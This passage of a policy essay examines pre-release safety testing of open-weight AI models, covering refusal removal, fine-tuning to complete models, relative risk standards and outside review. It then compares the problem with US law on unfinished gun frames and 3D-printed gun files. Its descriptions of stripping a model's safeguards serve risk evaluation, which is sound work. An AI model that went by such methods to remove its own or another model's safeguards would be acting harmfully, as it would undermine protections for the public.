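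There is still a good case for the relative standard. If a model that scores 57 is already available to download, withholding another that scores 57 barely hinders an attacker. But it deprives researchers of a model they could study, and defenders and small companies of one they could run on their own machines. Tse and colleagues accept that a release adds minimal risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and accessible.

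The relative standard is also easier to apply, since it only requires comparing two models on the same test. The absolute standard requires judging how high a model must score before it would let a novice do real damage, and the evidence for that judgment is poor.

Sometimes the relative standard is stricter. If the best open model scored 45, a new model scoring 58 would pass the absolute standard but add 13 points at once. OpenAI was right to ask both questions, but it treated the answers as part of a wider judgement and did not commit to withholding a model that failed either standard. A developer could keep small gains from adding up over a series of releases by always measuring from the best open model of some fixed date, but that would in effect be an absolute standard.

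Some AI companies' safety policies already let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do, and these clauses also apply to closed models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the policies of twelve companies and found such clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Anthropic's policy, for instance, said that the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer had already produced a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Stelling and colleagues worry that such clauses could let standards fall across the whole industry.

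### What the test could have missed

OpenAI filtered hazardous material, especially about biosecurity, from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. It did not try putting this data back. Instead, to see whether the removal mattered, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not halved. The two did about equally well in biology, which suggests that an attacker would gain little by restoring the halved datasets.

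This comparison is less informative about what the fully removed documents would add, and OpenAI concedes that further pretraining on them might achieve more than its own method. This is a serious gap for an unfinished model, because the developer could publish those same documents alongside the weights. Any test that involves finishing such a model should start with the materials released with it, and doing so would often cost little.

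The testers may also have achieved less than a skilled outsider could with the same materials. OpenAI admits that its training sets were fairly small and its software tools basic, and that more elaborate agent setups have done better in other research. But it tried several alternatives for cybersecurity, including training on successful solutions and letting the model choose among several next steps, and none added more than four percentage points. So the result doesn't seem to be due to one poor choice of method, at least for the methods of mid-2025.

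Training methods have improved since then, and the weights are still public. The s1 group got its worked solutions from a stronger model, and the models now available for this are much stronger than o3. OpenAI treats all three of its new models as High in both biology and cybersecurity (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). An outsider might use such a model to write better training data for gpt-oss, though the newer model's safeguards should make this harder in biology than it was in mathematics. Nobody seems to have measured how capable gpt-oss could become with today's methods. Tse and colleagues want developers to test again whenever training methods or tools change materially, but once a model is public, a new result can only warn people and inform the next release.

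Research has shown that a model that behaves well when released can behave differently after ordinary modification, even if the person modifying it isn't seeking a dangerous ability. Testing only for deliberate misuse may therefore miss changes that users make by accident.

Cost is a more practical problem. OpenAI had its own training system, private biology datasets and money for experts, including 19 scientists with doctorates to set the human score on one test and 12 on another. A university group or a small company has little of this. Tse and colleagues suggest lighter requirements for models well below the frontier, which makes sense for most releases. Lighter requirements work less well for an unfinished model, which can look far below the frontier because nobody has finished it.

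### Who checks the result

OpenAI got outside advice from METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, who made 22 recommendations, and it acted on 11 of them. It limited the recommendations to what its staff could carry out within 14 business days. METR reviewed only the method of the fine-tuning experiments and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It reports one material edit, the removal of a reference to an unpublished draft, and says that its conclusions did not change.

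This is much better than no review, but it left the decision entirely with OpenAI. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a changing standard, using an internal policy and without external oversight. They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. If they are right, the test had little effect on what attackers could download. Had OpenAI withheld gpt-oss after a bad result, attackers would have used one of the other models.

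Companies' written policies did not help much either. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' policies partly on whether they explain how later enhancements, such as fine-tuning and new tools, affect the assessment of a model's capabilities. Seven companies scored 10 percent or less on this criterion. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50 percent each. Anthropic's policy took widely accessible enhancements into account, and Microsoft promised to repeat evaluations at least every six months to keep up with advances in enhancements. OpenAI scored lower than both, although it had run the gpt-oss test only a few months earlier. The grades cover written commitments, so they can understate what companies do in practice, but they show that most companies have promised little for future models.

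### Testing a whole range of modified versions

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 goes further than OpenAI did. Tse and colleagues ask developers to reason about "a distribution of possible downstream model variants" instead of a single model. For Model K, these would include the original at 35, copies without refusals, versions adapted for harmless work, and the completed version at 70. A worst-case test finds the top of this range. A developer also has to consider how many people would end up with each version.

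Tse and colleagues consider worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open-weight release. They would let a developer publish weights without special restrictions only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and its likely modifications, including malicious fine-tunes. They also argue that an open-weight model should be treated as crossing a hazard line at a lower measured capability than a closed one, because its developer can't monitor or withdraw it. This safety margin would partly compensate for testers who draw less capability out of the model than outsiders later do.

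The framework is voluntary and does not specify how large the margin should be or how much a tester should spend. But it matters that Z.AI, a leading Chinese developer of open-weight models, has endorsed it. The framework cites the company's GLM-5.3 as an example of a cautious release. Z.AI published the model's weights in 2026, only after vetted security partners had tested the model and customers had used it through an API. The framework's short account of that release does not mention a fine-tuning test.

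The closest test in 2026 to the gpt-oss one was run by Thinking Machines on Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights that it released in July, and on Inkling-Small. Judging by the *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the test covered only the first part of OpenAI's procedure, the removal of refusals. The company gives its conclusions without the scores behind them.

Thinking Machines judged the release mainly by the relative standard. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company's models were not the most capable at the frontier, so the main question was whether they would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling would make a harmful capability easier to use, which comparing test scores alone would miss. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release, including FAR.AI, which looked specifically at weapons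 and cyber capabilities. Thinking Machines expects to need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

A limited search, which did not cover most of 2026's models, found no release that year whose developer had published a test with both parts of OpenAI's procedure. When Amazon (2026) released its open-weight model Ergo on December 1, it compared Ergo with six others, among them Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3, Mistral Large 4 and Inkling 2 Small. Some of these developers may have run such tests, published or not. Anyone applying the relative standard now would compare a new release with these models, so it can be considerably more capable than gpt-oss was and still add little to what people can already download.

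## Gun kits sold without a finished frame

A law that required tests like OpenAI's would have to define which unfinished models it covers. American gun law has faced a similar problem for decades. It regulates guns and a few of their parts, most importantly the frame. For years, companies sold almost-finished frames, often in kits with all the other parts needed to make a working pistol. Many sellers treated these kits as unregulated parts because the frame wasn't finished. In 2022 the federal government changed its rules to cover such kits, and the change has been litigated ever since.

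### What the law attaches to a firearm

Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968, shortly after the assassinations of Martin Luther King Jr. and Robert F. Kennedy. It had found that criminals could too easily get guns that were hard to trace, often by post. The US Supreme Court set out the Act's requirements in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), its main decision on gun kits. Businesses that make, import or sell firearms need a federal licence, must keep sales records, and must run a background check before selling to a private buyer. Makers and importers must also mark each firearm with a serial number. The background checks are meant to keep guns from people who are barred from owning them. The other requirements let police use the records to trace a gun found at a crime scene to its buyer.

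All of this depends on the definition of "firearm". Under the Act, a firearm is any weapon, including a starter gun, that fires, is designed to fire, or "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile by means of an explosive. The frame or receiver of such a weapon also counts as a firearm by itself, as do silencers and destructive devices. The frame of a handgun, or the receiver of a rifle or shotgun, is the main structural part that holds the firing mechanism. A barrel or trigger sold by itself is not a firearm, so a shop can sell one without a background check.

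From 1938, federal law counted "any part or parts" of a gun as a firearm. The 1968 Act kept only one part, the frame or receiver. Lawmakers explained in a House report that year that controlling every small part had proved impractical. ATF, the federal agency that enforces the Act, quoted the report in the proposed version of *Definition of “Frame or Receiver” and Identification of Firearms* (2021). Regulating one essential part is much easier than regulating all of them, but a company can avoid every duty by selling something just short of a frame.

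Under the Act, anyone who may lawfully own a gun can build one at home for personal use, and federal law does not require a serial number on it. This mattered little in 1968, because the equipment and materials cost too much for most people to make a reliable gun, but reinforced plastics and 3D printing have since lowered the cost.

### How sellers stopped short of a frame

The trade called the new products "80 percent" frames or receivers, a term ATF has never accepted. A typical one had the shape of a frame but still needed some cutting or drilling. Polymer80 sold a pistol frame that differed from a finished one mainly in having a few extra plastic tabs. A novice with common tools could remove the tabs and drill the missing holes in minutes.

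ATF decided whether such an object was a frame by looking at which machining steps remained. It did not consider what else came in the box. The receiver blank of an AR-15, a popular semi-automatic rifle, did not count if the buyer still had to cut out the cavity for the trigger parts and the maker had not marked where to cut. A seller could therefore leave the blank unmarked and supply a jig, a guide that shows the buyer where to cut and drill. The buyer got much the same help, and the blank stayed unregulated. In the terms used here for AI, ATF ran an as-shipped test and ignored the means of completion.

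Some critics thought ATF had opened this gap itself. The gun-control group Brady, California's attorney general and others told the agency that it used to ask how quickly and easily a buyer could finish a receiver, but that from about 2006 it asked only which machining steps were left. In its final rule, *Definition of “Frame or Receiver” and Identification of Firearms* (2022), ATF denied that it had changed its approach, because the steps left largely determine how quick the work is. The critics have some support from letters of the early 1990s, which the Supreme Court later cited, in which ATF classified as firearms some frames no more finished than Polymer80's.

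Companies that believed their kits were unregulated sold them without licences, background checks, sales records or serial numbers. Some advertised the lack of serial numbers and background checks, according to people who commented on the rule. Hobbyists bought the kits because they enjoyed building guns, and criminals bought them too. The finished weapons became known as ghost guns, and the government told the Supreme Court that its attempts to trace their owners had been "almost entirely futile".

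According to the Supreme Court, police and other agencies sent the federal government about 1,600 ghost guns for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. ATF's rule also shows a large increase, from 2,552 to 19,344, but that is less than eightfold instead of about twelvefold. The figures may differ because ATF revises old records as it gets better descriptions of the guns. ATF also thinks all the figures are too low, because some police forces record a home-made gun under the name of a commercial maker and others don't try to trace a gun with no serial number. Part of the rise could therefore come from better reporting.

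Local figures also rose steeply, though from small numbers. Commenters reported that New York police recovered 38 ghost guns in 2018 and 220 in 2020, and that Philadelphia police recovered 95 in all of 2019 and 287 in the first half of 2021. Nationally, ATF counted about 45,000 suspected home-made guns from 2016 to 2021 and linked 692 of them to homicides or attempted homicides. The count combines guns built from kits with guns that people printed or machined themselves.

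### What ATF changed in 2022

ATF published the final rule in April 2022, after more than 290,000 comments, and it took effect that August. Kits were only part of the reason for the rule. Since 1968 ATF had defined a frame or receiver as the part that houses the hammer, the bolt or breechblock, and the firing mechanism. That definition was based on the designs of its time. It suited revolvers, but most modern guns split these components between two parts, and many have no hammer. Some judges had begun to read the definition literally, and ATF warned that if other courts followed them, as many as 90 percent of guns in the country might have no regulated frame.

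Under the rule, a kit now counts as a firearm if its maker designed it to become a working gun, or if someone can "readily" complete, assemble or convert it into one. A partly complete frame also counts as a frame on the same terms.

ATF defined "readily" as "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", though not necessarily the quickest or easiest way possible. It listed eight factors:

- time: how long the work takes
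- ease: how difficult it is
- expertise: what knowledge and skill it needs
- equipment: what tools it needs
- parts availability: whether it needs more parts, and how easily the buyer can get them
- expense: what it costs
- scope: how much of the object has to change
- feasibility: whether the work might ruin the object or make it malfunction

The factors come from earlier court decisions about similar wording. ATF didn't assign them weights or cut-offs. If a kit takes ten minutes to finish but needs an expensive milling machine, the short time counts toward treating it as a firearm and the equipment counts against it, and the rule doesn't specify which factor matters more.

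Under the rule, an object does not count as a frame until it is "clearly identifiable as an unfinished component part of a weapon". An unformed block of metal or a can of liquid plastic therefore does not count, even if a skilled machinist could turn it into a frame in an afternoon.

The most important change for a comparison with AI is that ATF, when it classifies an item, may now consider the jigs, templates, moulds, tools, instructions and marketing materials that come with the item or that the seller makes available to the buyer. ATF explained that a jig can do the same job as marking the blank in the factory.

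| Item | Does it count as a frame or receiver? |
|---|---|
| A blank sold with a matching jig or template | Yes |
| A blank with at least one guide hole drilled or marked in the right place | Yes |
| A complete frame that someone has taken apart, damaged or cut up but not destroyed | Yes |
| An AR-15 receiver blank with no machining or marks in the critical areas, and no jig, tools or instructions that make it easy to finish | No |
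| A flat sheet for an AK rifle receiver, with no laser cuts or marks, and no jig, tools or instructions | No |

The first and fourth examples could involve the same piece of metal, which counts as a firearm once the seller adds a jig. A similar rule for AI would treat publishing Model K with its dataset differently from publishing it alone, even though the weights are identical.

ATF also cancelled its earlier decisions that particular unfinished frames were not firearms, because it had usually made those decisions without seeing the jig. A company can ask for a new decision before selling its product. It has to submit any jigs, tools, instructions and marketing materials it will supply, and the decision applies only to that combination. This is similar to testing an AI model together with everything the developer plans to release with it.

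Under the rule, people who build guns for themselves still don't have to mark them, and computer files for making guns aren't regulated. ATF estimated that the rule would cost just $14.3 million a year, and counted only 43 unlicensed manufacturers and 24 unlicensed dealers among the businesses affected.

### Selling the jig separately

If including a jig makes a blank count as a firearm, a seller can try shipping the jig separately. ATF had expected this. In explaining the rule, ATF (2022) quotes a passage that bars sellers from avoiding their duties by splitting the parts between "more than one box or shipment to the same person", or by conspiring with someone else to do so.

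In a later advisory, ATF warned that suppliers appeared to be selling blanks and the matching tools in transactions that only looked independent. In separate guidance, it described suppliers who appeared to be coordinating with other distributors so that each sold part of what the buyer needed. *ATF Issues Advisory on Frame/Receiver Final Rule, Warns Against Willful Violations*, by the compliance consultancy Orchid Advisors, lists the methods covered by the advisory, including shipping on different days, using straw purchasers, and setting up several companies to handle different parts of the business.

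These are only suspicions, which ATF worded cautiously, but they show where a rule about kits becomes hard to enforce. One company sending two boxes to the same customer leaves records. Two companies that each sell half a kit may be conspiring, or may have noticed the same demand independently. The rule doesn't clearly cover a seller whose customers buy their jigs from an unconnected firm. This corresponds to Model K's late variant, in which a stranger publishes the dataset.

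ATF also counts public instructions when it judges how easy a product is to finish, even if the seller did not provide them. When it tested one kit, the person building it used YouTube videos, and the agency's first example assumes a buyer with "online instructions". A blank that was hard to finish one year could therefore become easy the next because someone else posted a good video, so a seller would have to keep checking.

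It is much harder to say whether the rule reduced the number of ghost guns that police recover. The counts above end in 2021, before the rule took effect, and ATF did not estimate its benefits in numbers. A fall in later counts would not by itself show that the rule worked, because many states and cities also restrict unmarked guns, and lawsuits could drive kit makers out of business. A good study would compare states that already had such laws with states that had none, and account for changes in how police record these guns.

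### The Supreme Court and the 21-minute pistol

Gun makers, hobbyists and others sued before ATF could enforce the rule. They argued that the 1968 Act does not cover kits or unfinished frames, so ATF had no power to regulate them. A federal court in Texas agreed in 2023 and struck the rule down. The appeals court largely upheld that decision, holding that the Act covers no kit, however complete or easy to assemble. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court on March 26, 2025, by seven votes to two, in an opinion by Justice Neil Gorsuch.

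The Court treated the lawsuit as a facial challenge, a claim that the rule conflicts with the Act no matter which product ATF applies it to. This made the government's task easier, because the Court could reject the challenge by finding only that the Act covers some kits.

Gorsuch used Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit as his example, which contained all the parts for a semi-automatic pistol similar to a Glock. In ATF's test, a person who had never seen the kit made a working gun from it in 21 minutes with common tools. Under the Act, a firearm of this kind must be a weapon, and it must be able to fire, designed to fire, or readily convertible so that it can.

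For the first condition, Gorsuch began with ordinary language. "Weapon" is what linguists call an artifact noun, a word for something people make, usually for a purpose. People sometimes use such words for unfinished things when the purpose is clear. A writer may call her draft a novel, and someone may call the unassembled parts he bought at IKEA a table. A rifle taken apart for cleaning is still a weapon. An ordinary speaker could also use the word "weapon" for a kit that holds every part of a pistol, particularly one called "Buy Build Shoot".

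He then noted that the Act lists the starter gun as an example of a weapon, although it normally fires blanks at sporting events and needs work before it can fire a bullet. The Act also covers weapons that someone can convert, which would make little sense if every weapon had to work already.

The comparison with a starter gun also helped show that the kit met the second condition. A starter gun can't fire bullets, because its barrel is blocked, and it isn't designed to. It can be a firearm under the Act only because someone can readily convert it. An earlier court had found that a person without special knowledge could do this in under an hour, using a power tool from a hardware store. The Buy Build Shoot kit took no more time, skill or equipment, so if a starter gun is readily convertible, the kit is too.

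Comparing kits with the starter gun let the Court apply a vague standard without deciding how many minutes "readily" allows, because Congress had already named the starter gun as an object that meets the test. But the comparison settles only the easy cases. Suppose one kit takes 40 minutes with a hand drill, another takes three hours with the same drill, and a third takes 20 minutes but needs a milling machine and a trained machinist. The first is covered because it is as easy to finish as the starter gun. The other two are harder in at least one respect, and a judge can't determine from the comparison whether they are too hard.

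Gorsuch acknowledged this difficulty and compared it to the philosophical problem of the heap. If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, it's hard to say when it stops being a heap. Likewise, a few lines of text are not yet a novel, and a pile of logs is not a table. Some kits will be so incomplete, or so awkward to put together, that they are not weapons. The Court held only that the Act covers some kits, including this one. It did not say where the limit is and left harder cases for later.

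Gorsuch thought the plaintiffs' best argument was that Congress knows how to regulate parts when it wants to. Elsewhere the law covers a "combination of parts" for making a silencer or a destructive device, but the definition of a weapon has no such phrase. He agreed that this makes the definition narrower than those others, though he didn't think it excluded every kit.

The Court reached a similar conclusion about unfinished frames. Polymer80's frame needed only a few minutes' work to finish, and ATF had treated some unfinished frames as firearms for decades. The plaintiffs said they had no "quarrel" with the agency's earlier practice, which undercut their claim that only finished frames count as firearms.

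The Court did not decide whether material supplied with an object can change what the object legally is, which is the question that matters most for unfinished AI models. The plaintiffs argued that ATF should not consider jigs, tools and instructions when deciding whether something is a frame. Gorsuch replied that if this was a problem, it was "one for another day".

The argument from ordinary language may also help less with AI. It works when an unfinished thing has one obvious use, as a pistol kit does. An unfinished language model could become a coding assistant, a tutor or something dangerous, and its purpose is often clear only from the material released with it.

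### Two dissents

Justice Clarence Thomas thought the Court had rewritten the Act. Congress regulated every part of a gun in 1938 but later chose to regulate far fewer. The words "readily be converted" appear in the clause about weapons but not in the clause about frames, so in his view something a buyer must still convert into a frame is not yet a frame. ATF had argued this in court as recently as January 2021.

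He also rejected the majority's examples of novels and tables. People speak loosely in conversation, he wrote, but courts presume that Congress chooses its words more carefully. A starter gun and a rifle in pieces usually have working frames, while the kits do not. Gorsuch answered that the Act does not require a weapon to have a working frame, and that a gun complete except for one missing screw in its frame would surely count. This seems right, but a frame missing one screw is much closer to finished than one that still needs cutting and drilling. The starter gun supports the majority better than the novels and tables do, because it comes from the Act itself.

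Thomas objected most sharply to the provision on jigs. He reproduced two ATF photographs of unfinished receivers whose only difference was that one came with a jig and drill bits. Under the rule, that one was a firearm. He argued that a piece of metal does not become something else because of the items beside it. This is a serious objection about the meaning of the word "frame". It would have less force against a law that explicitly regulated kits, because such a law could forbid selling the receiver and jig together without a licence, whether or not the jig changes what the receiver is. The Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), notes that Congress can amend the definition to clarify which partly complete firearms it covers.

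Thomas also worried about how far the reasoning would extend. A federal law on machine guns also covers their receivers, and an appeals judge had pointed out that an owner can convert an AR-15 to automatic fire with cheap bits of metal, even a coat hanger. If the law treats an object as whatever someone could turn it into, millions of rifle owners might already have what counts as a machine gun. The majority replied that the two laws use different words and that the government did not classify AR-15 receivers as machine gun receivers. That reply addresses AR-15s but doesn't set a general limit. A careless definition of an unfinished AI model would have the same problem, since outsiders can make almost any open-weight model more dangerous.

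Thomas also cited a 1992 case about Thompson/Center Arms, which sold a pistol with a kit that a buyer could use to make a short-barrelled rifle. Such rifles were subject to a special tax. The justices could not agree on why the law was unclear, but a majority applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. Thomas would have applied the rule to gun kits too.

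Justice Samuel Alito dissented on narrower grounds. He agreed that the Act covered the two Polymer80 products the Court had discussed. But he doubted that a rule should survive just because some of its applications are lawful, and thought the parties had not properly argued the point. Under that test, he argued, plaintiffs would almost always lose, because an agency would have to write an extraordinarily bad rule to get every case wrong. Eight of the nine justices therefore accepted that the 21-minute kit is a firearm, but those eight disagreed about how to judge the rule as a whole.

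### Sellers who can't tell which side they are on

Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but worried that a company trying to obey the law might not know whether its kit counts as a firearm, and that a mistake could lead to fines or prison. He was partly reassured that violations of the rules on licences, records and serial numbers must be "willful", which means the government must prove the seller knew the conduct was unlawful. For background checks, the government must prove only that the seller knew the facts. Government lawyers had told the Court that they would probably not charge someone who was unaware of breaking the law. Kavanaugh expected them to keep to that, and suggested that if they did not, a defendant could object to a lack of fair notice.

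Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought this worry unfounded. She said that gun businesses had followed the Act for more than half a century, and that some companies had only recently begun trying to get around it. Anyone in doubt could send the product to ATF and ask, and failing to ask might itself suggest that a violation was willful.

Both had a point, because clear rules are easier to evade and flexible rules are harder to predict. If the law covered every kit that a novice could finish in under 60 minutes, sellers would know which kits were covered, but some would design kits that took 65 minutes to avoid the law. One commenter on the 2022 rule favoured the eight factors because they make it harder to design a product around a narrow definition. But a seller has to guess how ATF will weigh them. Asking the agency first removes much of the guesswork, though it causes a delay and each version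 of the product needs a separate decision.

On August 17, 2026, Texas judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the uncertainty was serious enough to make the rule unconstitutional (Reuters, *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules*, 2026). The Supreme Court had overturned his earlier ruling against the rule, but it had considered only whether ATF had exceeded its powers under the Act. This time the challengers relied on the Constitution.

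O'Connor held that the rule was too vague to satisfy the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which requires laws to give people fair notice of what they forbid. He also held that it violated the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms, because it restricted access to the parts people need to make or repair their own guns. He wrote that making guns at home was common in early America and "foundational to establishing our Nation".

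The ruling bars enforcement of the rule only against Defense Distributed, a company that makes some of the products, and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, with respect to some of those products. The foundation's director, Adam Kraut, welcomed the decision and called the rule "a mess". Eric Tirschwell of the gun-control group Everytown Law called the decision "egregiously wrong" and said that nobody has a constitutional right to buy or sell an untraceable kit without a background check. He expected the Justice Department, which had defended the rule in court under President Trump, to appeal promptly.

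The Second Amendment argument applies only to weapons, but a company could also use the vagueness argument against a rule on unfinished AI models if breaking the rule carried a penalty. A statute from Congress would avoid a dispute over an agency's powers like the one over ATF's that reached the Supreme Court in 2025, but it would still have to be clear enough for a developer to know before release whether its model was covered.

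## Gun-making files and instructions

ATF's 2022 rule treats a receiver blank as a firearm when it comes with a jig, but doesn't regulate computer files for making guns. Someone with a 3D printer can download a design for a pistol frame and print it without a blank or a jig, and whoever posted the design has supplied only information. Someone who publishes a dataset that completes another developer's model is in much the same position. American regulators and courts have argued for over a decade about whether the government may restrict gun files, and about how to distinguish a file that explains a gun from one that lets a machine make it.

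### How a file becomes a gun part

A designer draws the part in computer-aided design (CAD) software and exports it as a 3D model. A slicer program then divides the model into thin layers and converts them into G-code, the instructions that control the printer's movements and temperature. *Printing Violence* (2025), a report from the gun-control group Everytown, notes that people print guns the same way they print figurines, and that a reliable printer can cost as little as $250.

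Makers of the most common type of printed gun in the United States use a file to print the frame or receiver, the one major part that federal law regulates as a firearm, and buy the remaining parts without a background check.

### The dispute over Defense Distributed

Defense Distributed, the Texas company that won the August 2026 ruling against ATF's rule, began posting gun files in December 2012. The files included the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. According to the company, people downloaded its files millions of times before it stopped in May 2013. The State Department, which then controlled the export of most guns and the technical data for making them, treated posting such data on a public website as an export because foreigners could read it. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation sued the department in 2015. The parties settled in 2018, and the company put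 files back online that July.

New Jersey's attorney general threatened legal action the same month, and the company took the files down. For the next few months it mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. It resumed distributing them online in 2020, but now screens visitors and refuses New Jersey residents without a federal firearms licence and anyone outside the United States. This history comes from a 2026 appeals court opinion in the company's case against New Jersey, reprinted in Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026).

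Meanwhile, the federal government was moving export control of most non-military guns from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce doesn't usually control information that anyone can read, so its 2018 proposal would have left people free to post gun files. Many of the nearly 3,000 comments objected to this. The final version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020), kept export controls on some of the files.

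Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia sued anyway, arguing in part that loopholes would make the limits on posting easy to avoid, according to the Arms Control Association's *Controversial Firearms Rules Published* (2020). In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington State blocked the transfer for 3D-printing files. An appeals court lifted the order, and Commerce took over on May 26, 2021, according to the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021).

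### Files that are ready for the machine

Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, export controls generally don't apply to unclassified technology or software that people have made public without restricting its further distribution. Published material includes library books, talks at open conferences, posts on public websites, and manuscripts, algorithms and computer-readable datasets submitted for publication.

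Under paragraph (c), a gun file stays under export control even after publication if it is on the internet in an electronic format such as G-code and is "ready for insertion" into a machine that uses it to make a complete firearm, a frame or a receiver. Anyone posting such a file needs a licence first. International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate, BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021) explains that Commerce treats the post as a release to every country.

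The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the exception by arguing that these files are functional, since they can cause a machine to turn raw material into a gun. The exception did not cover books, magazines or the discussion of ideas. It also left Americans free to hand or mail machine-ready files to each other within the country, as Defense Distributed had done with its USB drives. The bureau was worried about easy, untraceable distribution over the internet. The exception therefore depends on how a file is distributed as well as on what it can do.

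If "ready for insertion" is read narrowly, a publisher could avoid the rule by posting the 3D model instead of the G-code, and the reader would only have to run a slicer. By May 2021, Commerce had issued guidance that a licence is also needed for any file, including a CAD file, that software can convert into machine code "with no or minimal additional information or manipulation" from the operator. So in little more than a year, Commerce had supplemented a fairly clear test of whether a file was ready with a second test of how much work remained. The second test is close to the one ATF applies to gun kits, and it brings some of the same uncertainty. As with kits, people who are unsure can request a classification, in this case from Commerce.

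The Commerce Department also addressed unfinished receivers a year before ATF published its rule on them. Its guidance, Bureau of Industry and Security (2021), confirmed that "80 percent" receivers were subject to export controls as receivers. At that time, a blank that a shop could sell in the United States without a background check might have needed an export licence.

Neither agency can recall files that are already public. Other websites still host Defense Distributed's early files, and Everytown cites a 2023 study that found more than 1,000 gun designs in 2,100 places online.

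### When computer code counts as speech

New Jersey went further than Commerce. In November 2018 the state criminalized distributing digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun component, if the recipient is in New Jersey and isn't registered or licensed as a manufacturer. The law explicitly includes CAD files and covers distribution by any means, including by post or on a website.

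Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation argued that the law violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, ruled against them.

The opinion, by Judge Cheryl Krause, separates two questions that people often run together. One is whether the First Amendment covers the code at all. If it does, the government has to justify restricting it, and may well succeed. If it doesn't, the government owes no such justification. The court held that the First Amendment can cover code but that coverage "cannot be assumed", because code is inherently functional. The person claiming it must show that the law burdens a use of the code that expresses or communicates ideas. To decide this, a court looks at:

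- whether the code is source code, which people can read, or object code, which is meant for machines
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom (or with what)
- what purpose it has
- what it communicates, if anything

The Sixth Circuit had been more protective of code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and compared code to a musical score, which most people also can't read. Krause answered that a score has no purely functional use. She borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, that robbing a bank is a very good way to teach someone how to rob a bank, but nobody has a right to do it. The example seems weak, since someone who publishes a gun file hasn't made a gun. Her comparison with aeronautical charts is closer. Courts have treated these charts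 as products outside the First Amendment, even though they convey information, because pilots rely on them much as they rely on a compass.

The claim failed because the plaintiffs described the files in too little detail. Some files were plain-text notes about gun laws, which the New Jersey statute doesn't restrict. The plaintiffs didn't identify which of the others could program a printer, or explain what those files communicated. They said only that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, and the court gave that assertion no weight. The trial court had offered them a chance to add detail, but they declined. The Third Circuit therefore never decided whether a CAD file or a machine-ready file for a gun is speech, and a more detailed complaint might have survived.

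The plaintiffs also called the law too vague, because a file that one programmer "may" use could be useless to another. The court read the phrase to mean that the file is able to program a printer to make a gun, which is a question of fact for a jury. Six months later, Judge O'Connor in Texas found ATF's "readily" standard for kits too vague. Two rulings by different courts on different laws are limited evidence, but they suggest that a rule may be easier to defend if it depends on what a file can do rather than on how easily someone could finish making a gun.

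In August 2026 the plaintiffs asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. Defense Distributed argues that a court should first accept that the First Amendment covers code, and only then consider what the code does. Courts already do this with threats and incitement, which count as speech even when the government may punish them. The argument is fairly strong, because a law can restrict speech the First Amendment covers and still be upheld. In 2001 the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech and still upheld the law against distributing it. But the government would have to defend many more laws in court, possibly including those against computer viruses.

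The petition also asks whether the case belongs in Texas, so the justices could take it to settle that issue without deciding the question about code. New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the Court asked for a response and the state filed one on November 25, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). As of December 2, the docket showed no decision on whether to hear the case. A federal trial court in Florida has already adopted the Third Circuit's approach.

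### Making the printer refuse

Because the files are so hard to contain, some states are turning to regulation of 3D printers. Everytown wants printer manufacturers and software companies to add algorithms that detect gun parts and block their printing, and it wants lawmakers to regulate the technology for the same purpose. Schwaar (2026) reported in *What This Week's Texas Ruling Means for New York's 3D Printer Gun Blocking Law* that in August 2026 New York was implementing a printer-blocking law and California was considering similar requirements. This approach is attractive because governments can find printer manufacturers much more easily than anonymous file sharers.

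Schwaar raises two constitutional doubts. Printer software would have to decide when a shape counts as a gun part, which courts are still arguing about. The laws might also violate the Second Amendment right to make guns at home that O'Connor recognised. O'Connor's ruling doesn't affect state laws, so for now these are only possible grounds for challenging them. In practice, a designer could probably defeat a check on shapes by splitting a frame into pieces, or by adding material for the user to cut off, much as Polymer80 left plastic tabs on its frames.

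For AI, the equivalent of the printer is the computing service on which someone completes a model. A requirement that hosted fine-tuning services block dangerous training would apply regardless of who published the data. But it would not cover people who train on their own hardware, and several of the completion experiments described earlier took fewer than 30 GPU-hours.

### Four items that could complete a model

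None of these gun laws applies to AI, but we can apply their reasoning to Model K, which scores 35 as shipped and 70 once completed. Suppose someone publishes one of four things: a paper describing how to complete K, the dataset, the training script, or an adapter they have already trained on the dataset.

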